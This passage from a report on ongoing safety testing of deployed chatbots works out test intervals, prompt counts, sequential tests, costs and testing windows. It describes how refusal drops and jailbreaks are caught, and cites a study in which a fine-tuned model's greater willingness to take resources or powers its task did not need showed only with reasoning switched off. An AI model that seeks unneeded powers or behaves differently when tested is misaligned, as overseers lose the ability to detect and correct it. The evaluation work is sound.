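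One of the changes that SecureBio detected in autumn 2026 shows how the rule would work. Claude Opus 5.5 began to answer many more harmless prompts but refused as many hazardous ones as before. It would therefore pass the refusal check, and if a new search for jailbreaks also found nothing worse, the developer could log the change and carry on.

Grok 4.7 would fail because its refusal rate fell by more than the five-point limit. Under the rule in the example, xAI would have to reassess the safeguards before making the change. An outside group that noticed the drop after the change should reassess them as soon as it could.

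## Working out the interval and the sample size

An outside group can respond to a drop like Grok 4.7's only after noticing it. How soon it notices depends on how often it tests and how many prompts it sends each time. The group can calculate both from rough figures for the cost of testing and the harm from an unnoticed change.

### The cheapest interval

Suppose an assessment round costs *c* dollars and a programme runs one every *T* years, so it spends *c*/*T* a year on testing. Safety-relevant changes occur at random, *L* times a year, and each causes harm worth *h* dollars a year until a round detects it. A change is equally likely to occur at any point between two rounds, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. Altogether:

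yearly cost = *c*/*T* + *LhT*/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

*T* = √(2*c* ÷ (*Lh*))

If we assume that a round costs $20,000, that six changes occur a year, and that each undetected change causes $100,000 of harm a year, the best interval is 0.258 years, or about 3.1 months. Rounds then cost about $77,500 a year, and undetected changes cause the same amount of harm.

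If automation cut the cost of a round to $2,000, the best interval would fall to about one month. Each round would cost a tenth as much, but the programme would run about three times as many, so yearly spending on tests would fall only about threefold, to $24,500. The harm would also fall about threefold.

The interval doesn't have to be exact. Testing twice as often as the formula recommends, or half as often, raises the total cost by only 25%.

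Maintenance engineers have long studied the same problem. Kamins (1960), in *Determining Checkout Intervals for Systems Subject to Random Failures*, sought the interval with the most readiness per dollar. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* minimises the same sum of checking costs and expected losses, and adds a schedule for planners who don't know how likely a failure is. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* also gives the half-interval delay for failures that occur evenly between checks.

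Baker (1990), in *How Often Should a Machine be Inspected?*, solves a version of the problem exactly. In the paper's example, a machine fails about once in 100 days, earns $1,000 a day while it works, and costs $100 to inspect and $5,000 to mend. The most profitable interval is 4.66 days, and the square-root formula gives 4.47 days. Inspecting every ten days instead would reduce the profit from $906 to $894 a day.

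The two methods can give very different results when several changes are likely between rounds. Baker's method assumes a machine that can't fail again until someone repairs it, whereas the square-root formula adds up the harm from every undetected change. With the assumed values, about 1.5 changes occur in each 3.1-month interval. If only the first caused harm, a $20,000 round would buy an average of two harm-free months, worth about $16,700, and it would be cheaper never to test. With $2,000 rounds the difference nearly disappears, as Baker's method gives an interval of 1.2 months, close to the square-root formula's result.

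Adding up the harm is reasonable when changes such as a loosened classifier and a new tool expose users to different dangers, but it exaggerates the harm when a second jailbreak only gives access to information that the first already exposed.

### Tests that miss changes

The formula also assumes that every round catches every change. If a round catches a change with probability *d*, independently of earlier rounds, the change waits half an interval for the first round and then, on average, another 1/*d* − 1 whole intervals:

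average delay = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2)

When *d* is 0.5, the average delay is one and a half intervals. The best interval falls from 3.1 months to about 1.8, and the total yearly cost rises from $155,000 to $268,000. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* derives exact schedules for tests that can miss failures, including cases where the failure rate varies over time.

More frequent testing helps only if a later round might catch what an earlier one missed. In *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, a set of slides on industrial safety equipment, Rausand and Lundteigen separate the faults that a test can reveal from those it can't. Repeating the test won't reveal the second kind, which stay hidden until an overhaul or a real emergency exposes them.

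Language models can have faults that repeating the same test won't reveal. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and tested whether the model would decline resources or powers that its task didn't need. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, it declined 1.2 points less often than a version trained only on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30 points. An assessor who tested only with reasoning on could have repeated the test every day without finding the change.

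Suppose half of the six yearly changes are of a kind the round can never detect. Only the other three should count in the formula, which lengthens the best interval to 4.4 months. The same 50% detection rate can therefore justify testing more or less often, depending on why the test misses changes. If it can never detect some kinds of change, the money is better spent on a different test.

Rausand and Lundteigen also add repair time to the delay. This raises the total harm but doesn't change the best interval, because repairs take the same time however often the programme tests.

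### Putting a price on harm

The least certain number in the formula is *h*, the yearly harm from an undetected change. Programme staff know roughly what a round costs, and monitoring gives them some idea of how often a service changes. But nobody observes *h*, which depends on how many people would misuse the model, whether they would succeed, and how much damage they would do. If one adviser puts *h* at $10,000 and another at $1 million, the best interval is 9.8 months for the first estimate and one month for the second. Because the formula takes a square root, a hundredfold disagreement about *h* becomes a tenfold disagreement about the interval, which is still too wide to settle a budget.

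The person who chooses the figure may have an interest in it. Abbas and colleagues point out that a company can make a deployment look acceptable by choosing a low figure for its losses, for example by counting refunds and fines but not the harm to users and third parties. They want outsiders to help set such figures and the company to publish them with reasons.

A programme can also choose an interval without *h*. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) estimates how quickly a firm's agent drifted between evaluations and, from that, how soon an old result stops being informative. After about five weeks without an evaluation or an update, the firm could no longer tell whether a change as large as its biggest update had happened. The estimate is rough because it uses only fourteen batches of tests. The study counts only drift that the firm's change log doesn't explain, since a firm can test after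 each update it knows about. A programme that tests after every announced change should likewise leave those changes out of *L* when it schedules its regular rounds.

The formula fails for irreversible harm because it assumes harm builds up steadily and stops when the fault is detected. If a chatbot gives an attacker a working method on the first day, finding the fault a week later instead of three months later may change nothing. A very large *h* only shortens the interval, and even a daily test comes after the change is in service.

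Abbas and colleagues treat a severe harm as "a budget to respect, not a cost to trade". Industrial safety works in a similar way. According to HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, operators should show that the average probability of a safety system failing when needed is low enough for the risk. For a single safeguard that breaks *L* times a year, this probability is roughly *LT*/2, so the longest acceptable interval is

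*T* = 2 × tolerable probability ÷ *L*

If a safeguard breaks once a year and the programme accepts a 2% chance that the safeguard is broken at any given moment, the programme has to test it about every 15 days. This interval does not depend on the price of a test. If testing that often is impossible, the developer needs a second safeguard or has to test each change before users get it.

### How many prompts a test needs

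Frequent tests are of little use if they are too small to detect the changes that matter. To plan a test that would notice a drop like the one SecureBio recorded for Grok 4.7, from 88.5% to about 80%, an assessor chooses a false-alarm rate, usually 5%, and the power, which is the probability of detecting a real drop of that size, usually 80%. If the two runs use different, independent prompts, each needs

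*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two refusal rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution for a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. The formula gives 284, and a slightly more careful version of it gives 287, so about 290 prompts per run is a sensible target. An assessor who wants to miss only one such drop in twenty, instead of one in five, needs about 480 prompts.

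Smaller changes take more prompts to detect, and a drop half as large would take about 1,000 per run. Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only shifts of 11 to 23 points, so finding "no significant change" with a test that short does not rule out a smaller one. Kaplan also found that the model that marked the answers contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise, so extra questions improved precision more than a better marker would.

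#### Using the same prompts twice

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. Some prompts are easier to refuse than others, and that variation cancels out when each prompt serves as its own control. What matters then is how many prompts change outcome:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²] ÷ (*a* − *b*)²

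Here *a* is the share of prompts that the chatbot used to refuse and now answers, and *b* is the share that it used to answer and now refuses. If *a* is 10.5% and *b* is 2%, the drop is again 8.5 points, and about 130 prompts are enough, less than half as many as with separate sets. The advantage shrinks if more prompts switch in both directions. With *a* at 14.25% and *b* at 5.75%, the test needs about 210 prompts.

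An assessor can estimate *a* and *b* from earlier rounds. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, calculates sample sizes for separate prompt sets and can simulate tests in which the same questions are hard for both models.

#### Asking the same prompt again

Repeated answers are no substitute for different prompts. Sending 29 prompts ten times each produces 290 answers, but if one prompt is unusually easy to refuse, all ten of its answers reflect that. Miller's formula for the variance of a score separates the two sources of noise:

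variance = (variation between questions + variation between answers ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*

Increasing *K*, the number of answers per question, reduces only the variance between answers to the same question. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance between answers to the same question is 1/6. Ten answers to each of 29 questions are then about as informative as single answers to 73 questions. The gain could be smaller still for a refusal test, because a model that nearly always refuses some prompts and nearly always answers others varies little when a prompt is repeated.

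Repeating prompts is more useful when the assessor only wants to know whether the service's answers to those prompts have changed. It can also take less work than writing new prompts, but the assessor should average the answers to each prompt before calculating the margin of error.

Paraphrases and translations of a question cause the same problem. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error 1.9 times as large on a mathematics test that repeats each problem in several languages, and three times as large on a reading test with many questions per passage.

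#### Failures that never appear

Suppose a chatbot refuses all 400 prompts in a test. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a chatbot that fails on a small share of prompts will often get through 400 of them without a failure. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce no failures in only 5% of tests:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

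If a chatbot refuses all 400 independent harmful prompts in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.75%. If users sent a million similar requests a year, up to 7,500 could get a harmful answer. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the chatbot would have to refuse all of 3,000 independent prompts. Even then, the limit would apply only to requests like those in the test, and attackers will look for different ones.

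### Repeated tests and false alarms

A 5% false-alarm rate is tolerable for a single test but too high for weekly testing. In a year of weekly tests on an unchanged chatbot, assuming the 52 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, and the expected number of false alarms is 2.6.

Real weekly tests are not fully independent if they all use the same original run for comparison. If the chatbot happened to refuse unusually often in that run, it will seem less safe in every later week. Repeating the original run several times at the start reduces this risk. Testing conditions can also affect results. Kaplan's unmodified model gave results up to about three points apart on different servers, so a programme shouldn't treat a difference of that size as a change in the model.

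The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 52, so that a weekly result counts only if chance would produce it about once in a thousand tests. With a different set of 290 prompts in each run, a weekly test would then detect Grok's drop only about a third of the time. But the next test is only a week away, so if the misses are independent, the average delay is still under three weeks. If both runs use the same 290 prompts, and *a* and *b* are 10.5% and 2%, each weekly test detects the drop about 80% of the time.

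A programme that follows ten models in five subject areas needs a further correction, because it makes 50 comparisons a week. *evalci* applies its corrections to every comparison the assessor ran, including any they might prefer not to report.

#### Tests that allow constant checking

Some assessors prefer to check the results as they come in and stop when the evidence is clear. With an ordinary test, this produces too many false alarms, because each check is another chance for noise to trigger one. Sequential tests avoid this problem because they are designed for repeated checks. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, use a type of sequential test called testing by betting.

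A simple version could test for a fall in refusals from 88.5% to 80%. The assessor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and sends prompts drawn at random from the test set. The assessor multiplies the stake by 1.74 (0.20 ÷ 0.115) each time the chatbot answers and by 0.90 (0.80 ÷ 0.885) each time it refuses. If the refusal rate is still 88.5%, this is a fair bet, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the assessor checks. If the rate has fallen to 80%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 100 prompts.

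This example assumes that the assessor knows the original rate exactly. The test works best when the change happens before testing starts. While the chatbot stays the same, the stake usually shrinks, to about 0.08 after 100 prompts, so a later change takes longer to detect because the stake must first recover. The assessor could reset the stake to 1 every quarter and raise the threshold to 80, which keeps the chance of a false alarm over the year at or below 5%. Detection would then take about 150 prompts.

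Zhou and colleagues' full method tests whether an update made a model more accurate, made it less accurate, or changed its accuracy by no more than a set tolerance. The third result is valuable to a safety programme because when an ordinary test finds no significant change, the model may be stable or the test may have been too small to detect a change.

One method uses a language model as a judge to predict the results and has people check a selection of them. Having people check mainly the cases where the judge is unsure is meant to save money, but it can backfire because one confident mistake can change the result a lot. In experiments, a standard method that selects cases this way needed more human labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%.

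### A schedule with three tiers

Full rounds of testing find more kinds of change than cheap tests do, but they cost too much to run every week. Rausand and Lundteigen describe how plant operators combine partial and full tests of shutdown valves. Fully closing a valve stops production, so operators frequently move it partway to check that it isn't stuck, and close it fully at longer intervals. A programme for language models can likewise run cheap tests often and full rounds less often, and add a medium-sized suite for particular events.

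| Tier | When to run it | What it includes | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check | Weekly | The same hazardous and harmless prompts each time, with a strict alarm threshold | Repeat the check after an alarm, then run the medium suite |
| Medium suite | After an announced change or a confirmed alarm | At least 290 hazardous prompts, harmless prompts, agent tasks and a short search for new jailbreaks | Run a full round if a result crosses a limit set in advance |
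| Full round | At the calculated interval, and for every new model | All tests, with new questions, expert red-teaming, and reasoning both on and off | Publish a report and set new baselines |

We can estimate what this might save by again assuming six changes a year, each causing $100,000 of harm a year. Suppose the provider announces three of the changes, and the programme runs a $5,000 medium suite as each one takes effect. A $50 weekly check looks for the other three. The medium suite and the weekly check each miss 20% of their changes, however often they are repeated, so 1.2 changes a year go undetected until a full round, which catches everything. The best interval between full rounds is then √(2 × 20,000 ÷ (1.2 × 100,000)) years, or about seven months.

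| Yearly cost | Full rounds only | Three tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly checks | None | $2,600 |
| Medium suites | None | $27,000 |
| Full rounds | $77,500 | $34,300 |
| Harm before detection | $77,500 | $37,300 |
| Total | $155,000 | $101,200 |

The medium suites include 2.4 a year that are run after real alarms. If the weekly check used the ordinary 5% threshold and the programme didn't repeat the check after an alarm, 2.6 false alarms a year would add another $13,000 a year. If a law or company policy required a full round every six months, the programme would have to follow that instead of the seven-month result.

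The saving depends on what the cheap check can detect. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested monitors that use a cheap evaluation and run a stronger one when something looks wrong. The monitors cost between 21% and 28% as much as running the strong evaluation every time and raised no false alarms. But one setting that cost 28% as much missed the drift in 53% of runs, and one of the cheapest missed it in 95%, compared with 2% for the full evaluation. A programme should therefore test its cheap check on deliberate changes, such as a weakened system prompt, before using it to postpone full rounds.

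A change in the model that marks the answers can also set off an alarm. To check for this, the assessor can have the current marker rescore saved answers from the original run. If the old answers get different scores, the marker has changed, and the alarm is weak evidence of a change in the chatbot.

While the medium suite is running, the developer may need to act on the alarm. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists human review, a fallback system and suspending a particular feature among the possible responses. Suspending a feature is easiest to justify when the possible harm is irreversible, since a false alarm then does much less harm than a delay.

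After a year, the programme can replace the assumed number of changes with its own count. If it finds twelve changes instead of six and the tests miss the same share, the interval between full rounds falls from seven months to about five. If it finds none, the true rate could still be as high as three a year, by the reasoning used for failures that never appear.

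## Costing an assessment round

The interval calculation used an assumed cost of $20,000 per round. A programme can replace this with its own figure by pricing each part of a round. It also needs to separate the one-time cost of building a test from the recurring costs of maintaining and rerunning it.

| Part | Building the test | Keeping it usable | Each rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage | Trial runs | Trying out new questions | Every prompt and task, on every model |
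| Computing for agent tasks | Setting up the environments | Repairing them when software changes | Machines that host the tasks |
| Expert time | Writing questions and marking schemes, setting human baselines | Replacing leaked or saturated questions | Red-teaming and checking marks |
| Human trials | Design and ethical approval | Updating the tasks | Participants, supervision and laboratory time |
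| Secure facilities | Fitting out | Rent and access control | Staff time on site |
| Analysis and reporting | Planning the statistics | Linking old and new scores | Reading transcripts and writing the report |

yearly cost = building cost ÷ years of use + upkeep + rounds × (fixed cost per round + models × cost per model)

Only the cost of running the test grows with the number of rounds, so a test that was expensive to build can still be cheap to repeat. For RE-Bench, METR's test of research engineering, human experts made 71 attempts at the tasks to set a baseline, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). At up to eight hours each, the attempts took up to 568 hours, which would cost $56,800 at an assumed $100 an hour. One pass by a model costs $140 to $840 in computing.

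Materials can cost even more than experts. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that a client had asked the testing company EquiStamp for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, using serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. EquiStamp would have to buy them on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Ten would cost up to $1 million, and each would lose much of its value as a test item once somebody published it.

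Keeping the tests up to date is a recurring cost, even if the programme never tests an extra model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, released a new version of its Intelligence Index in October, nine months after the previous major version. The company added two benchmarks, upgraded three and removed three. In one of the upgraded tests, it removed saturated and public questions, wrote new ones and corrected faulty ones. Esposito and Zhang expect replacement questions to become more expensive as models improve, because fewer experts can write questions that are hard enough. They assume this rising cost in their theoretical model rather than measuring it.

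### Published prices

Most published prices cover model usage and computing, which are the easiest costs to record. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research by Epoch AI, gives prices for a question benchmark. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports the cost of a large set of agent tests, known as HAL. For expert work, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates the cost of an outside audit.

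| Type | Published figure | Date and models | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question benchmark (GPQA Diamond, science questions) | $0.30 per question, later $0.0004 | January 2025, OpenAI's o3; mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna | Model usage, for a score of 75% |
| Agent benchmarks (HAL) | About $40,000 for 21,730 runs | October 2025; nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1 | Model usage and computing, across nine benchmarks |
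| Replicating research papers (PaperBench) | About $9,500 for 20 papers | April 2026 estimate; an agent using o1 | Model usage, computing and automated marking |
| Expert audit | $300,000 to $600,000 | January 2026 estimate; no particular model | Several weeks to a few months of specialist work |

At the question benchmark's two prices, a 1,000-question test would cost $300 or 40 cents.

HAL's runs cost $1.84 on average, but the cost varies widely. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that a single software task cost between $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 and $32 with Claude Opus 4.1. The median cost of running one agent through the HAL benchmarks in that analysis was about $800. HAL ran each combination of model and scaffold only once. Hugging Face estimates that running each one eight times to measure how consistent the results are would raise HAL's total cost from $40,000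 to about $320,000.

Spending more on a run doesn't reliably bring out more ability. Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most of their comparisons. On a web navigation test, one agent using Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another using GPT-5 cost $171 and completed 42%. A tester with money for better elicitation might therefore learn more by trying a second scaffold than by giving the first a larger budget.

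Costs also depend on how they are calculated. Because inconsistent accounting can distort comparisons between agents, *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated the costs in 58,197 HAL task records using one standard method of counting tokens. A programme should save its token counts, including those for repeated input billed at a discount, so that it can apply the same price list to every round.

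Some safety tests need little staff time per run because models carry out most of the testing. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) tests how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. One model plays 100 invented users, with two conversations each, and another answers up to 35 questions about every conversation. Practising clinicians helped design the users and the marking scheme, so experts do much of their work before the first run.

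The audit estimate is much less certain than the computing bills, as *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges. The estimate covers a company's safety and security practices as well as its models. More thorough audits might cost $1 million or more, and continuous ones several million dollars a year. Published prices for laboratory trials and secure facilities are scarce, so a programme needs its own quotations. A trial with 100 participants would cost $200,000, assuming $2,000 per participant for pay, supervision and laboratory time.

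### Why some costs fall while others rise

Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. It also found that the cost of running the best-scoring model on the same benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

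These findings are compatible because the first concerns a fixed level of performance and the second the best performance available. Suppose tokens become ten times cheaper, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many tokens. The old score then costs a tenth of what it did, while the better score costs ten times what the old one originally did.

A safety programme benefits from only part of the 13-fold fall because it can't choose to test only the cheapest model. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra at around 15% of the cost per task. A customer can save money by switching to Sol, but an assessor has to test both models as long as people use both. Gundlach and colleagues found that companies rarely change a proprietary model's token prices after release, so retesting the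 same snapshot doesn't get much cheaper either.

The most capable models can be expensive even when their developers cut prices. Anthropic charged 75% less for reading stored input with Claude Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task. Its successor, Fable 5.2, averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes per task, according to Artificial Analysis measurements reported in the blog post *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026).

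The programme can choose which models mark answers, play users or search for jailbreaks, so it benefits when prices for those models fall. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of long web searches, estimates that collecting the answers cost $1,812. Preparing the marking criteria and checking sources cost another $677, and judging cost $454. If the last two costs fell by a factor of 13, the total would drop from $2,943 to about $1,899, or by 35%. The programme would first have to check the cheaper marking model against saved answers.

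### Testing windows before release

A programme may have enough money for a round but not enough time. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed.

| Model and release | Outside tester | Documented window |
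|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR came closest to the Code's figure with GPT-5, which it received four weeks before release, although its evaluation took three weeks. GPT-4.5 came out before the Code existed. The list may not be representative, because many developers don't disclose how long testers had. Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the research for the list and a person only spot-checked it, but the entries quote the developers' and testers' own reports.

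A short testing window can leave a tester without a conclusion to report. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another on 26 January, before the model's release on 5 February. It gave no formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

By July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting days instead of the weeks they used to get. They often shared a single access point with other testers and soon reached its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed these problems to the arrangement being voluntary, which means testers have to stay on good terms with the companies.

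A provider's usage limit can matter more than the size of the budget. Suppose a suite requires 500 agent runs, and each takes 45 minutes, the average for Fable 5.2. That is 375 hours of runs. They finish in under a day if 20 run at a time, but take nearly eight days if the provider allows only two at a time. UK AISI had about that long to assess Claude Opus 4.5. A tester with that much time would have none left to repeat a failed run or follow up a surprising result.

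When the testing window is short, testers can write the questions, set up the environments and try them on an older model beforehand. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up one benchmark could take a person a week, and that their shared software cut this to hours. The software also runs tasks on hundreds of virtual machines at once, so evaluations that took weeks finish within hours if the model's provider allows enough requests. Expert red-teaming is harder to speed up, because people need time to learn how a new model behaves.

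### Cheaper reruns and their errors

#### Running fewer questions

A programme can save money by dropping questions that hardly distinguish between models. Hugging Face reports that tinyBenchmarks reduced the knowledge test MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. The savings are smaller for agent tasks. Ndzomga cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% by keeping only those solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts.

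The shortened agent tests ranked models well but predicted their full scores much less reliably. With the best selection methods, rank correlations with the full test stayed between 0.90 and 0.96, even for new scaffolds. The short tests predicted 90% of the variation in full scores (*R*²) in the easiest comparison, but only 65% for new scaffolds and 54% when Ndzomga held out a random fifth of the agents. This matters for safety because a danger threshold is a level of ability, regardless of how models rank. Ndzomga advises against using the method to make claims about absolute capability.

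A subset of tasks chosen using old models can be especially misleading about a much better model. Suppose a cyber test has 100 tasks. Existing models always solve 40, solve another 40 about half the time, and never solve the last 20. The programme keeps only the middle 40 and estimates the full score by assuming that every model solves all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones. A new model then solves 36 of the middle tasks, so its estimated score is 76%. If it also solves 15 of the hard tasks, its true score is 91%. If the danger threshold is 80%, the short test would wrongly place the model below it.

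Ndzomga found that dropping the hardest tasks improved rankings. A test for dangerous capabilities should still include them, because a new ability would show up there. Every new model should also get the full test, with the subset used only for later checks on that model.

Refusal tests can't be shortened as much as the MMLU result suggests, because detecting a drop like Grok 4.7's takes about 130 prompts even when both runs use the same set.

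#### Choosing the next question from the last answer

An adaptive test selects different questions for each model. It relies on an item response model, which puts a model's ability and a question's difficulty on the same scale:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

If *p* is the chance of a correct answer, the answer gives *p*(1 − *p*) units of information about the model's ability, which is highest when *p* is 50%. A question with a 50% chance of success gives 0.25 units, about five times the 0.0475 units from a question with a 95% chance. The test therefore starts with a question of medium difficulty, updates its estimate of ability after each answer, and picks the next question so that *p* is close to 50%. It stops when the estimate's margin of error is small enough.

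tinyBenchmarks used an item response model to choose a fixed set of 100 questions, so its 2% error doesn't show how accurate an adaptive test would be. An adaptive test also depends on difficulty estimates from older models. If a hard question has leaked, a correct answer makes the new model look more able than it is, and the test then moves to questions that are too hard for it.

Adaptive testing suits short questions better than agent tasks. The tester has to wait for each result before choosing the next task, which is impractical when each run takes 45 minutes and the assessment must finish within a week. Models also get different questions, so the tester cannot use the question-by-question comparison that halves the required sample size. A weekly check for changes should therefore use a fixed test set.

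#### Automated marking with spot checks

In *VERA-MH*, clinicians who rated the same conversations agreed with one another at 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Belli and colleagues report agreement of at least 0.77 between the clinicians and the model that marks the conversations. The model therefore agrees with clinicians about as well as they agree with each other, though both could be wrong in the same way about what a good response is.

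The choice of marker can greatly affect the cost. According to Hugging Face, marking one PaperBench attempt costs $66 with o3-mini and about $830 with o1. Across 20 papers, the cheaper marker saves over $15,000, which would pay for a lot of human checking.

Suppose a round produces 3,000 answers and a person needs three minutes to mark each one. Marking them all by hand takes 150 hours, while checking a random 200 takes ten. If the person disagrees with the automated marker on ten of the 200, the marker's estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points. The programme should also check which kinds of errors the marker makes, because mistaking harmful answers for refusals makes a chatbot look safer than it is.

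#### Using somebody else's results

A programme can avoid some runs if another group has published the individual answers. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared collection of evaluation results, estimates that running 230,000 combinations of model and benchmark would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, with a middle estimate of about $220,000, or roughly a dollar per combination. Reuse therefore saves far more on a $9,500 PaperBench run than on a simple question test. The reused result has to come from the same snapshot with the same settings, and it can't show whether the service has changed since.

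### A yearly budget for ten models

The following budget is for a hypothetical programme that tests ten models. All its numbers are assumptions except the $3.26 per agent run, which is HAL's median cost for a software task in Ndzomga's analysis.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, per model per round | 3,000 answers at $0.05, including marking (assumed) | $150 |
| Agent tasks, per model per round | 500 runs (assumed) at $3.26 (published) | $1,630 |
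| Expert red-teaming, per model per round | 40 hours at $150 (assumed) | $6,000 |
| Checks on marking, per model per round | 10 hours at $100 (assumed) | $1,000 |
| Analysis and report, per model per round | 20 hours at $100 (assumed) | $2,000 |
| Software repairs, per round | 50 hours at $100 (assumed) | $5,000 |
| Building the suite, per year | $300,000 over three years (assumed) | $100,000 |
| New questions, per year | 400 at $150 (assumed) | $60,000 |

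One round on all ten models costs $112,800, in addition to the $160,000 a year for building the suite and writing new questions.

| Yearly cost | Two rounds | Four rounds | Twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage and computing | $35,600 | $71,200 | $213,600 |
| Experts, checks and reports | $180,000 | $360,000 | $1,080,000 |
| Software repairs | $10,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Building and new questions | $160,000 | $160,000 | $160,000 |
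| Total | $385,600 | $611,200 | $1,513,600 |
| Average per model per round | $19,280 | $15,280 | $12,613 |

The average cost falls as the programme tests more often because the cost of building the suite is spread over more rounds. An extra round costs $11,280 per model under any schedule, and this is the figure to use in the interval formula. The budget leaves out secure facilities and human trials. Adding the $200,000 human trial once a year would raise the cost of the two-round schedule by about half.

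Staff time makes up 80% of the cost of each extra round, so cheaper tokens would hardly reduce the total, but more expensive models could double it. If every agent run cost $26.54, the average for Fable 5.2, a round would cost $229,200 and the monthly schedule about $2.9 million a year. The programme should therefore base its budget on the prices of the models it expects to test, and keep a reserve for repeated runs. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard one agent's results from an expensive set of runs after finding that test data had leaked into the agent.

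The programme could still test every month for about half the price of twelve full rounds by running four full rounds and eight light ones. A light round includes all the questions, half of the agent tasks and two hours of analysis per model, with no new red-teaming. It costs $16,650 for ten models, including the software repairs, so the yearly total would be $744,400. The light rounds would reveal many changes in refusals and agent performance, but a jailbreak that only an expert would find could stay hidden until the next full round.

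## Funding assessment as a continuing programme

Research funders often pay for projects with a fixed end date, which suits building a test better than keeping it in use. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million British fund that awards up to £200,000 per project. The maximum grant is about $268,000 at October 2026 exchange rates, less than the $300,000 assumed for building the suite in the ten-model budget. Because the fund supports research, its grants needn't cover upkeep, but a programme would then need another source of money for that.

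If nobody funds repeat assessments, the researchers publish their paper and move on to other projects when the grant ends. Nobody reruns the test when a provider replaces the model, or notices when the questions leak or the leading models all score 99%. Officials keep citing the first scores because there are no newer ones.

Cases like this are hard to document because nobody has to announce that the reruns have stopped. Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed a developer who didn't know whether anyone used their benchmark. Developers in that position can't easily warn users that the scores are out of date.

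BioTIER is an example of a safety benchmark that its developers kept running. SecureBio posts the repeated results on a public dashboard because model developers' safety reports describe safeguards only at launch or just before it. Anthropic, for example, introduced Claude Opus 5.5 as having safeguards similar to those on Claude Fable 5.1. Readers could not have known from that description that the model would soon answer many more harmless biology prompts. The repeated testing was only a month old when SecureBio reported on it, so it is too early to tell whether it will last.

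Esposito and Zhang offer an economic explanation for why upkeep gets too little money. Everyone who relies on a test's scores benefits when the test stays valid, but whoever maintains it captures only a share *α* of that benefit. For society as a whole, it would be worth spending more on upkeep until an extra dollar brought only a dollar of benefit. A private maintainer stops earlier, when

*α* × extra benefit to society = extra cost

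The shortfall can be large. If the benefit grows with the square root of spending, a maintainer that captures half of the benefit will spend a quarter of the ideal amount, and one that captures a tenth will spend 1%. Esposito and Zhang therefore call for sustained public or quasi-public funding.

### Two ways to spend $1.2 million

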